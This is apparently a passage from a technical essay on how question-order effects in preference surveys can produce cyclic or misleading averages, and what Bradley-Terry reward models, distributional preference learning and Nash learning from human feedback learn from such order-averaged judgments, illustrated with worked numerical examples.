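| People learn what they want as they answer | People have finished learning before they give the answers being averaged, so the orders give similar results. | 73%, if the earlier question helped people reach a better view |
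| People construct a preference while answering | The average describes how often people choose an option across a stated set of situations, and those situations are the ones of interest. | 37% and 73%, each with its order |
| Values are underdetermined | The people affected have good reason to accept averaging as a way of settling the question. | No single figure until someone chooses and defends a rule |

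## Can averaging consistent rankings produce a cycle?

Yes. If different question orders lead people to rank the options differently, the average can contain a *cycle*, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, even though nobody contradicts themselves in any session. A cycle needs at least three options, so the journalists survey couldn't produce one.

### Three rankings that average to a cycle

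Suppose each annotator compares three summaries of an article by answering three questions: a or b, b or c, and c or a. The first question asked brings one criterion to mind, and the annotator uses it for all three answers.

| First question | Criterion | Resulting ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | Accuracy | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b or c | Readability | b, c, a | b | b | c |
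| c or a | Brevity | c, a, b | a | c | c |

Each row is a consistent ranking. But if a third of annotators start with each question, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two-thirds of the time. Full counterbalancing would produce the same cycle. Three questions have six possible orders, two starting with each question, so the three rankings would get equal weight.

This example is invented, but it follows a well-known voting paradox. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Three voters with the rankings in the table are enough. Here, question orders take the place of voters, so people with identical dispositions can produce the cycle.

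The paradox can even occur within one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 cases. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in three buildings and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught.

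AI researchers have found the same problem when people's preferences really differ. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) argue that models that give each AI system a single score, such as Bradley-Terry, can misrepresent a population whose combined preferences form a cycle. Their method instead gives the systems a set of probabilities that no other set would beat on average. For the three summaries, each probability would be one third.

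### How strong the cycle can be

A ranking can't include all three of "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so it includes at most two. If p(ab) is the share of choices for a over b, any average of strict rankings must therefore satisfy

p(ab) + p(bc) + p(ca) ≤ 2.

This is the *triangle inequality*. Many papers write it in the equivalent form p(ab) + p(bc) − p(ac) ≤ 1, using p(ca) = 1 − p(ac). If the three rates are equal, none can exceed two-thirds, so the summaries example is the strongest possible balanced cycle. For up to five options, a set of choice rates can come from a mix of strict rankings if and only if every group of three options satisfies the inequality. With six or more options, the rates must also meet further conditions.

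Choices can break the inequality without forming a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mix of rankings could produce these choices, because any mix that matched the first two rates would place the alumni centre above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

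The inequality also assumes that every comparison draws on the same mix of rankings. Suppose each question about the summaries brought its own criterion to mind, instead of the first question setting the criterion for the whole session. Everyone would then choose a over b for accuracy, b over c for readability and c over a for brevity. Each rate would be 100%, so the three would add up to 3, even though each answer would follow a consistent ranking at the time.

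Real annotators wouldn't follow the criterion perfectly, which weakens the cycle. Suppose their choices under each order follow a Bradley-Terry model, with the same reward gap between first and second place as between second and third.

| Reward gap between neighbours in the ranking | Choice of the higher neighbour within one order | Each link of the averaged cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 50.5% |
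| 1 | 73% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 59.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% |

Any positive gap produces a cycle, but a small gap produces one that would be very hard to detect.

### Why two equally weighted orders can't cycle

Two strict rankings can't average to a cycle. If one has more than half the weight, the average orders every pair the way that ranking does. If the weights are equal, every pair they disagree on is tied.

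Two equally weighted orders also can't produce a cycle if the choice rates under each order follow a Bradley-Terry model. Let σ(t) = 1/[1 + exp(−t)], which the model uses to turn a reward difference t into a choice rate. Let x be the reward of a minus the reward of b under order 1, and let y be the same difference under order 2.

1. The average rate for a over b is [σ(x) + σ(y)]/2, so a beats b when σ(x) + σ(y) > 1.
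2. Since 1 − σ(y) = σ(−y), this is the same as σ(x) > σ(−y).
3. A larger reward difference always gives a higher choice rate, so this means x > −y, or x + y > 0.
4. The sum x + y is the total reward of a across the two orders minus the total reward of b.

So a beats b exactly when a has the higher total reward. Because this holds for every pair, the options are ranked by total reward and can't form a cycle.

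The proof depends on the equal weights. In the next example, order 1 gives the ranking c, b, a and order 2 gives a, b, c.

| | Reward difference, order 1 | Reward difference, order 2 | Choice rate, order 1 | Choice rate, order 2 | Average, 50/50 | Average, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −1 | 2 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 57.5% | 51.4% |
| b over c | −1 | 2 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 57.5% | 51.4% |
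| c over a | 2 | −4 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 44.9% | 53.6% |

With equal weights, the average ranks the options a, b, c. If order 1 has 60% of the weight, as it might when a designer copies the mix of orders in deployment, the averaged preferences form a cycle. The cycle appears whenever order 1 has between about 55.9% and 62.2% of the weight. Above that range, the average ranks the options c, b, a.

This happens because choice rates flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%. Under order 2, the reward difference between a and c is twice the difference between a and b, but the choice rate is only 98%, compared with 88%. The stronger preference therefore adds little to the average, so as the weight moves towards order 1, the comparison between a and c reverses before the other two.

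With more than two orders, a cycle can occur even if every order is used equally often. For example, if three of five orders produce the first set of choice rates and the other two produce the second, using all five equally gives the same 60/40 average. Such a cycle will be weak, though. Even if the reward differences in order 2 are enormous, and the weights and order 1 are chosen to make the cycle as strong as possible, the three rates can't all exceed about 55%.

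### Finding the source of a cycle

An analyst who finds a cycle in pooled answers can look for its source by comparing single sessions, the choice rates under each order, and the pooled rates.

| Source of the pooled cycle | Single sessions | Choice rates under each order |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | Few cycles, all due to slips | No cycle |
| Disagreement between people | Few cycles, all due to slips | A cycle under at least one order |
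| People whose own preferences are cyclic | Many cycles | Usually a cycle |
| Sampling error | No particular pattern | No stable pattern |

Sampling error can often produce a cycle. Suppose the population is evenly split on all three pairs, and different people answer each question. There are eight equally likely combinations of majorities, and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of samples will contain a cycle, whatever their size. If each person instead answers all three questions from a ranking chosen at random, about 9% of large samples will contain a cycle.

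To establish a particular cycle, an analyst has to show that all three rates are above 50%. For an 80% chance of showing this for one pair at the 5% level, the analyst needs about 70 people if the true rate is two-thirds, about 2,700 if it is 52.7%, and about 10,500 if it is 51.4%, as in the 60/40 example. Showing it for all three pairs takes more people.

Searching for any cycle raises the risk of a false alarm because there are many to check. Five options can form 20 three-way cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the triangle inequalities together. When the observed rates break an inequality, the closest rates that a mix of rankings could produce lie on the boundary of what the inequalities allow. The usual chi-squared test is wrong there, so Regenwetter and colleagues use a version designed for boundaries.

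They applied this test to the best-known evidence for cyclic preferences, a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed to choose in cycles, and asked them to compare each pair of five gambles 20 times. Six of the eight broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one person's violation was statistically significant. Of 107 data sets that pooled answers from different people, only four showed a significant violation, about as many as chance would produce.

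Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 people and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. The test detected about 77% of violations in simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen sets of rates that no mix of rankings could produce. Finding so few violations in the experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that most of the choices could have come from changing but consistent rankings.

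### Why the analyst needs whole sessions

Passing the test doesn't prove that anyone's rankings were consistent. Birnbaum (2011) shows this in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* with two invented sets of 100 sessions.

| | Consistent sessions | Cyclic sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sessions | 33 rank a, b, c; 34 rank b, c, a; 33 rank c, a, b | 66 choose a over b, b over c and c over a; 34 choose the opposite each time |
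| a over b | 66% | 66% |
| b over c | 67% | 66% |
| c over a | 67% | 66% |

The two sets have almost identical choice rates and both satisfy the triangle inequality, even though everybody in the second set gives cyclic answers and nobody in the first does. Birnbaum concludes that researchers should analyse each person's full pattern of answers. A preference dataset that stores each comparison separately, with no annotator or session attached, lacks the information needed to tell the two sets apart.

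A few cyclic sessions don't show that anyone has cyclic preferences, because people make slips. If someone with a settled ranking has a 10% chance of getting each of three comparisons wrong, about 9% of their sessions will contain a cycle. Birnbaum estimates the slip rate by asking the same question twice in a session. If a person's slip rate is e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so someone with a 10% slip rate will give different answers 18% of the time. This method underestimates the slip rate if people remember and repeat their first answer.

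Birnbaum also objects that the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues assumes that a person's answers are independent of each other. In their experiment, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in repetitions close together than in repetitions far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013), which Regenwetter co-wrote, responds that tests Birnbaum later developed to support his objection have unknown false-alarm rates, and that the data pass an established test of independence.

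Independence is a poor assumption for question-order effects, whoever is right about the gambles. In the summaries example, the first question determines all three of a person's answers, so an analyst should cluster by person when estimating uncertainty.

The two sides agree there is little evidence of people with cyclic preferences. Birnbaum reports an estimate of only 1% in one study of gambles. He does point to one participant in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues who preferred C to B, D to C, E to D, but B to E in 12 of 20 repetitions, though he accepts that this could be due to chance.

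Cyclic preferences could be more common when people weigh several criteria at once. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that goes back to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May, in which a person prefers whichever option is better on two of three features. An annotator who judged the summaries this way would choose a over b for accuracy and brevity, b over c for accuracy and readability, and c over a for readability and brevity. This cycle would appear in every session and under every order, so changing how the orders are averaged wouldn't remove it.

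### Measuring cycles among many options

With many options, researchers often count three-way cycles. The Kendall-Smith coefficient turns the count into a score between 0 and 1. For an odd number of options n with N cycles, it is

1 − 24N/(n³ − n).

A score of 1 means there are no cycles, and five options can have at most five cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that the count can be misleading, because one reversed pair can create many cycles. For example, if c beats a but every other pair follows the ranking a, b, c, d, e, there is one cycle and the score is 0.8. If the only exception is that e beats a, there are three cycles and the score is 0.4.

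A low score may also reflect indifference. In *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) study the score a large population of options would have and show how to calculate a valid confidence interval for it from a sample. The population score is zero whenever every option wins half of its comparisons on average. This happens if a coin flip decides every comparison, or if the options fall into three equal groups that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. An analyst who finds a score near zero would have to look at the choice rates to distinguish these cases.

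Another approach is to test how far the data depart from a model with one score per option. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a must add up to zero, because the score differences cancel. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests of this kind for comparisons with numerical results, such as the points difference in a basketball game, and discusses extending them to simple choices. In the paper's simulations, these tests detected departures much more often than the Kendall-Smith method.

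Preferences can depart from a Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2026), also by Singh and Davidov, splits a set of preferences into a part that fits one score per option and a cyclic part. A cycle appears only if the cyclic part outweighs the scores. In the two-order example, the three log-odds add up to 0.40 with equal weights and 0.25 with 60/40 weights, so the equal-weight average departs further from the model, but only the 60/40 average forms a cycle.

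For choices between two options, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a similar cyclic part to the Bradley-Terry model. But a cyclic part estimated from pooled answers could come from averaging over orders. Singh and Davidov don't count a departure as truly cyclic if it arises only because the scores change over time or with some other variable. Question order is such a variable, so an analyst should repeat the test within each order.

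These methods also need comparisons that form a closed loop, such as a with b, b with c, and c with a. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt and no comparisons across prompts has no such loops, so no test could find a cycle in it. Averaging over orders could still affect its choice rates.

### Conditions that rule out a cycle

The simplest condition that rules out a cycle is that every question order gives the same majority on every pair. The size of each majority can still vary with question order, but the average will have the same ranking as each order. If the average has a cycle but no single question order does, every order must disagree with the average on at least one pair.

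Averages also can't cycle if all the rankings are *single-peaked*, which means the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less as they get further from it in either direction. For example, question order might change whether people want a short, medium or long answer, but their rankings are still single-peaked if nobody ranks the medium answer last.

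If the medium answer is never ranked last, the only ranking that puts short above medium is short, medium, long. So if short beats medium, more than half of the weight is on that ranking, which means short also beats long. This rules out the cycle in which short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. The same argument starting from long rules out the opposite cycle. The result holds for any weights, and it extends to more options because, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note, any longer cycle must contain a three-way cycle when every pair has a winner. It doesn't apply to the summaries example because each summary comes last in one of the rankings.

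The condition applies to the individual rankings, not just to the majority under each order. In the 60/40 example, the majority rankings are c, b, a and a, b, c, and neither puts b last. The average still cycles because some choices within each order go against the majority.

A designer can also avoid cycles by averaging rewards instead of choices. If each option has a reward under each order, its average reward is a single number, so the averages always form a ranking, possibly with ties. In the 60/40 example, a's average reward exceeds b's by 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, and b's exceeds c's by the same amount, so the ranking is a, b, c.

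However, this requires the rewards under different orders to be on the same scale. Choice rates alone can't show whether the reward differences under order 2 are larger because people felt more strongly or only because they answered more consistently. If halving those differences puts the two orders on the same scale, the average difference between a and b becomes 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, and the ranking reverses to c, b, a.

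## What does a reward model learn from order-averaged answers?

A Bradley-Terry learner always produces a ranking, even when the averaged choices form a cycle. With enough data and evenly spread comparisons, it ranks options by *Borda count*, the average rate at which an option is chosen over the others. The top-ranked option can still lose most of its direct comparisons with another option.

### Question order as hidden context

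*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for any information that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include who the annotator is, which criterion they apply, and the day of the week. The paper doesn't mention question order, but order fits the definition if the reward model doesn't receive it.

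In their model, someone in context z gets utility u(a, z) from option a. The person chooses the option with the higher utility, or either with equal probability if the utilities are equal. The learner receives only p(a, b), the rate at which people choose a over b across all contexts. If z is the question order, p(a, b) is the order-averaged choice rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning ranks the options by Borda count under three main conditions:

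- There is a finite set of options and unlimited data.
- The data compare every pair of options equally often.
- The learner can give each option any reward, whatever rewards the others have.

The proof compares the choice rates that the fitted model predicts with the actual ones:

1. At the best fit, no small change to a single reward can improve the result. For option a, this means that the predicted rates of choosing a over each other option c have the same total as the actual rates: Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).
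2. The actual total is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of other options.
3. A higher reward means a higher predicted rate against every opponent. So if r(a) is greater than r(b), the predicted total for a is greater than the predicted total for b.
4. The predicted totals equal the actual ones, so a also has the higher Borda count. Equal rewards imply equal Borda counts in the same way.

When one option always wins, the best-fitting rewards can grow without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues allow a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation in step 1 to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

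The proof uses only the averaged choice rates, so the learned reward is the same whether those rates combine different people or the same people under different orders. But the effect on people can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The reward model learns to favor answers that omit the grant, which harms the minority who need it. When answers differ by question order, there may be no such minority, because each person would choose a under some orders and b under others. The designer also sets the weights of the orders, whereas the weights of rich and poor applicants depend on how many of each give feedback.

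Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if context shifts each option's utility by a random amount, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. Carryover often doesn't meet this condition. In the journalists survey, for example, the question about American reporters pushed people towards one particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

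### A majority choice that comes second

Suppose that orders with 60% of the weight lead people to rank three responses a, b, c, and the other orders lead them to rank b, c, a. Response a then beats b and c 60% of the time each, and b always beats c. The Borda counts are:

- a: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
- b: (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7
- c: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

The learned reward is therefore highest for b, although a beats both other responses. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the three rates gives b a reward 0.31 higher than a's and 1.55 higher than c's.

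| Comparison | Actual choice rate | Rate the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The model gets each rate wrong but matches each response's total. If the designer removes c, the fitted reward for a is 0.41 higher than for b, even though nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Response c comes directly after b in both rankings, so it could be b with a spelling mistake. Including this inferior copy changes whether the reward model favours a or b.

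Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. Counting b and c as half a response each would reduce b's lead over a from 0.31 to about 0.11, but b would still come first. The correction's guarantee requires choice rates to change gradually as responses become less similar, which would make people nearly indifferent between near-copies. The guarantee doesn't apply here because everyone prefers b to c.

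Putting b first is not obviously a mistake, because b never comes last, while question orders with 40% of the weight put a last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options over those with a narrower majority. This can be a good argument for a compromise between people who want different things, but it is weaker for question orders if the orders that put a last merely confused people.

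If the first ranking has weight w, the Borda count of a is w and that of b is 1 − w/2, so a comes first only when w is above two-thirds. When w is between one-half and two-thirds, the reward model scores b above a, although a wins every direct comparison.

The ranking also depends on how often the designer asks each question. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training finds the Bradley-Terry choice rates closest to the actual ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example, a comes first if the designer asks about a and b more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs.

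Replacing the answers about each pair with a single majority label before training, as Halpern and colleagues say many developers do, can also change the result. Response a would then win both of its comparisons and receive the highest reward. Two developers with the same answers could therefore train their systems towards different responses if only one of them took majorities first.

Later training can magnify a small difference in reward. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to the original model's probability times exp(β × reward), where β sets how much weight training gives the reward. If the original model gives a and b equally often and β is 10, b's lead of 0.31 in reward makes the trained model give b about 21 times as often as a.

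### A cycle that looks like indifference

In the balanced cycle of three summaries, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two-thirds of the time. Every summary has a Borda count of (2/3 + 1/3)/2 = 1/2, so the learner gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% choice rate for every pair. It would learn the same rewards from people who flipped a coin for each comparison.

The training loss is only a weak sign of the cycle. The average loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected), is 0.693 when the model predicts 50% for every comparison. A model that predicted the true rates would have a loss of 0.637. A developer who looks only at the rewards, or only at the loss without knowing its lowest possible value, could easily miss the cycle. Comparing the pooled choice rates with the model's predictions reveals it.

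An unbalanced cycle produces a ranking that can look more informative than it is. In the earlier example with two orders weighted 60/40, a beat b 51.4% of the time, b beat c 51.4% of the time, and c beat a 53.6% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.489 for a, 0.500 for b and 0.511 for c, so the learner ranks them c, b, a. This ranking agrees with the majority on only one of the three pairs.

### Why a fixed questionnaire is worse

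Using a single fixed order avoids mixing rankings from different orders, but it also makes the order effect part of the reward and removes the evidence that the effect exists.

In the summaries example, if the designer always asks "a or b?" first, everyone judges by accuracy and ranks the summaries a, b, c. Suppose their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1 between neighbouring summaries. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when a Bradley-Terry model can match the choice rates exactly, the best fit does so. The fitted rewards would therefore be right for that order, but nobody could tell from the perfect fit that a different first question would have put b or c on top.

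If the designer randomizes the order, the rewards learned from the pooled answers are equal, even though nobody ranks the options equally under any order. But a designer who recorded the orders can see that the share choosing a over b ranges from 12% to 73%, depending on which question comes first. A questionnaire with a fixed order doesn't allow this comparison, however many people answer it.

A fixed order can also create false differences between topics. Suppose that 60% of rested annotators prefer a detailed answer to a short one, but only 40% of tired annotators do. If questions about cooking always come early and questions about law always come late, the reward for detail is +0.41 on cooking and −0.41 on law. A system trained on these rewards would give shorter legal answers because the annotators were tired when they judged that topic. Shuffling gives both topics the same mix of rested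 and tired judgments. If a quarter of the judgments come from tired annotators, 55% favor detail on each topic, and the reward for detail is +0.20 on both.

### Learning a range of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* to detect hidden context. The model learns a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single reward. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values. A wide distribution suggests that people's judgments of the response vary with something missing from the model's input.

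They first tested this on synthetic data in which a hidden variable affected only some of the options. The ordinary learner's rewards closely followed the Borda counts, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional learner gave wide distributions to the affected options.

Their second test used a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models didn't receive the criterion used for each pair. The researchers then checked whether each model scored safe or harmful responses higher when the prompts were *jailbreaks*, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

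| Reward model | Judgments used in training | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average reward | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional rows are for the version with fixed reward values. Its average reward favoured harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from the cautious score, which uses the 1st percentile of each distribution and so penalises responses on which the two criteria disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the share of variation in reward that the responses themselves explained. In the version with means and variances, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone,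 but 0.53 for both together.

A developer could use the same measure to look for order effects by comparing data from one fixed order with data from random orders. But question order, disagreement between people and carelessness can all widen the distribution, so its width alone doesn't identify the cause. A cautious score would also penalise a response that people love after one question and dislike after another, which makes sense only if avoiding bad reactions matters more than pleasing people on average.

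The method would miss the balanced cycle even if it learned each summary's reward distribution perfectly. Each summary ranks first under a third of the orders, second under another third and last under the rest, so all three have the same distribution. The cycle comes from how their ranks change together across orders, which the method ignores because it treats the rewards of two responses as independent when it compares them.

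Later work often tries to represent the context. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral choices about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of priorities and weights them using recorded information. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train separate reward models for groups of annotators or adapt one to each user. These methods can help when people disagree with each other, but if the same people answer differently under different orders, sorting them into groups leaves the order effect in every group. A personal reward model trained on one user's answers from many sessions would still average over that user's question orders.

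### When a reward function can match the majorities

In the 60/40 example with rankings a, b, c and b, c, a, the learning method causes the failure, since a reward function that ranks a first exists. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the same proportions with five annotators in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They also ask when a reward function exists that gives the majority's choice in every pair the higher reward.

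They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, the rewards would have to fall at every step and still return to their starting value. If there is no cycle, one option beats all the others. The analyst can give that option the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

Liu and colleagues assume that each person has one strict ranking, and they exclude people with cyclic preferences because no system could align with even one such person. Question order can create an intermediate case, where a person has a consistent ranking in each session but their majority preferences across sessions form a cycle. No single reward function can match those majorities.

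They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with as few as three annotators. Their proof draws each annotator's ranking independently from a model in which the whole population's choice rates follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so the cycles come from having a limited number of annotators. The proof therefore doesn't show that averaging over question orders will almost always produce a cycle, especially since the same people's rankings under different orders may agree on most pairs. Their simulation with three responses is more relevant. It put random weights on the six possible rankings, and a cycle appeared about 6% of the time.

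### Choosing a mix of responses instead

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids giving each response a reward. It trains a model to predict how often people choose one response over another, and then looks for an unbeatable *policy*, or set of probabilities for giving each response, much as Ma and colleagues did for comparisons between AI systems. In its simplest form, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it gives these results for the examples in this section:

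| Averaged choices | Bradley-Terry learner | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b and c 60% of the time, b always beats c | b first | Always a |
| Balanced cycle | All rewards equal | a, b and c a third of the time each |
| Weak cycle: 51.4%, 51.4%, 53.6% | c slightly ahead | b 57% of the time, a and c about 22% each |

In the first row, a is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is always the Condorcet winner when one exists, and otherwise a mix of several responses. Removing c from the first example would therefore leave the answer unchanged.

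In a three-way cycle, the probability of each response is proportional to the lead between the other two. Response b gets the largest share in the third row because c beats a by 7.1 percentage points, while the other two leads are 2.7 points. Leads ten times as large would produce the same mix. The mix is therefore a poor measure of how strong the preferences are, and a small error in the estimated rates can change it considerably.

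Liu and colleagues value mixing because it preserves minority preferences. This makes sense when a third of people really want each summary. If everyone's ranking depends on the first question, a random summary doesn't serve a minority. It may not suit the user who receives it either, since someone who has just been thinking about accuracy is as likely as anyone else to get the brief summary. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different approach, in which the policy reflects the sizes of groups in the population. If the "groups" were defined by question order, the designer would determine their sizes.

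Halpern and colleagues report another advantage of the equilibrium. When annotators' choices follow Bradley-Terry models with different rewards, the equilibrium has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. For order effects, the guarantee would apply to average utility across orders, which is meaningful only if a unit of utility is worth the same under every order.

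### Whether a more detailed reward model would help

Many reward models turn a prompt and response into a list of numerical features, then turn the features into a score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides such a model's avoidable error into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people treat differently. The *agreement cost* is the error that remains because one score per response can't match all the choice rates among the responses the features do distinguish.

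In the balanced cycle, the avoidable error is 0.693 − 0.637, or about 0.057 per comparison. If the features can't distinguish a from c, all of this error is embedding loss, because merging the two makes every choice rate 50%. If the features distinguish all three summaries, the error is just as large, but all of it is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues found the same movement in experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. The total error was often lowest with a medium number of features. Extra features can't raise the lowest possible error, because a learner could still give the same score to responses that the new features distinguish. Where the total rose, something else must have caused the rise, such as imperfect training or limits on the scores.

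More detailed features of the responses can't remove the error caused by question order, because the same two responses appear under every order. Conversations are a partial exception, because when the prompt includes earlier turns, the model has some information about what the annotator had just read and can learn a different reward for each history. It still has no information about the comparisons the annotator made in other conversations.

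## Which orders should be averaged over, and with what weights?

The right weights depend on what the average is for. Equal weights are easy to use, but they make the result depend on which questions the designer includes. The designer can instead weight each order by how often people face it in deployment, but only if the designer can observe those orders. A designer who is unsure can collect answers under balanced random orders and choose the weights for the average separately.

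### When the weights change the result

In the journalists survey, let w be the weight on the order that asks about American reporters first. Support for admitting communist reporters is then 0.37 + 0.36w, which passes 50% when w is 0.13/0.36, or about 0.36. (With the 36% that retellings often print, the threshold is about 0.38.)

| Weight on American question first | Would admit communist reporters | Would admit American reporters | Reward for admitting communist reporters, compared with refusing |
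|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 66% | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 71% | −0.23 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 78% | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 85% | +0.65 |
| 1 | 73% | 90% | +0.99 |

Other conclusions don't depend on the weights. American reporters have more support than communist ones in every row, because they lead by 29 points under one order and 17 under the other. In the 1980 repeat, a majority would admit communist reporters under both orders, so any weighting gives a majority for admitting them.

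An average lies between the lowest and highest order-conditional rates, so a majority that holds under every order holds for any choice of weights. If the majority reverses under even one order, giving that order enough weight reverses the average too. An analyst who already knows the 37% and the 73% can choose weights that produce either majority, so the designer should fix the main weights before seeing any answers.

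### Equal weights and the list of questions

The main argument for equal weights is that they avoid an arbitrary choice when the designer has no reason to favour one order. They are also easy to use, since a computer can shuffle the questions for each person and the analyst can pool the answers. With only two orders, equal weights also limit the possible error, because the result is halfway between the two rates. In the journalists survey, that result is at most 18 points from the result for any other weights.

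However, an average that weights all orders equally still depends on which questions are in the survey, so it isn't neutral. Suppose the interviewers add an unrelated question, and carryover from the American question affects only the question directly after it. The three questions have six orders, and the communist question comes directly after the American one in two of them. Average support is then 37% + 36%/3 = 49%, so there is no longer a majority for admission, even though the added question doesn't itself change anyone's opinion.

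The average can also move the other way. Suppose the added question is about American broadcasters in Russia and has the same effect as the one about American reporters. Suppose also that the effect lasts through the interview and that asking both questions has no more effect than asking one. The communist question then follows at least one of the two American questions in four of the six orders.

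| Questions in the survey | Share of orders in which carryover affects the communist question | Average support for admission |
|---|---|---|
| Communist and American reporters | 1/2 | 55% |
| The same, plus an unrelated question | 1/3 | 49% |
| The same two, plus American broadcasters | 2/3 | 61% |

An equally weighted average can also include orders that make no sense, such as those that put a follow-up question before the question it refers to. Removing these orders helps, but it doesn't make the remaining ones equally relevant.

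### Three meanings of deployment

A designer can instead use *deployment-matched orders*, which copy the order distribution of the setting where the learned reward will be used. The reason to do this is to predict answers in that setting more accurately. If 90% of people there hear the communist question first, about 41% will favour admission (0.9 × 37% + 0.1 × 73%). The equal-weight average of 55% would wrongly suggest that a majority favours it.

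But predicting choices accurately isn't always a good goal. If most users make their choices when they are tired, a system trained on deployment-matched orders will learn what tired people choose. The mix of orders in deployment may also change after training, and unequal weights can produce a cycle that equal weights avoid, as in the earlier 60/40 example. A designer who matches the orders to deployment should therefore be able to explain why the system should follow the choices people make there.

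"Deployment" is also ambiguous. It could mean the annotation project, in which case the pooled answers already have the right weights. Their average predicts what similar annotators would choose in another round of the same work. This is useful for checking label quality, but annotators may judge dozens of unrelated responses in a row, which ordinary users rarely do.

Deployment could also mean the sequences that users will face. An app might ask its users to choose between two responses after they have answered other questions, and its records would show how often each sequence occurs. An ordinary conversation is less like a sequence of preference questions. A user who has just asked a chatbot about accuracy may care more about accuracy in the next response, but hasn't answered a preference question or committed to a position. The designer needs evidence that the two situations affect people's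 judgments in the same way before treating them as equivalent.

In many settings, a system writes an email or summarises an article, and the user reads the result without being asked to compare anything. No distribution over question orders matches these settings. Answers to questions asked first avoid carryover from earlier questions, but the question itself can still change what people think about.

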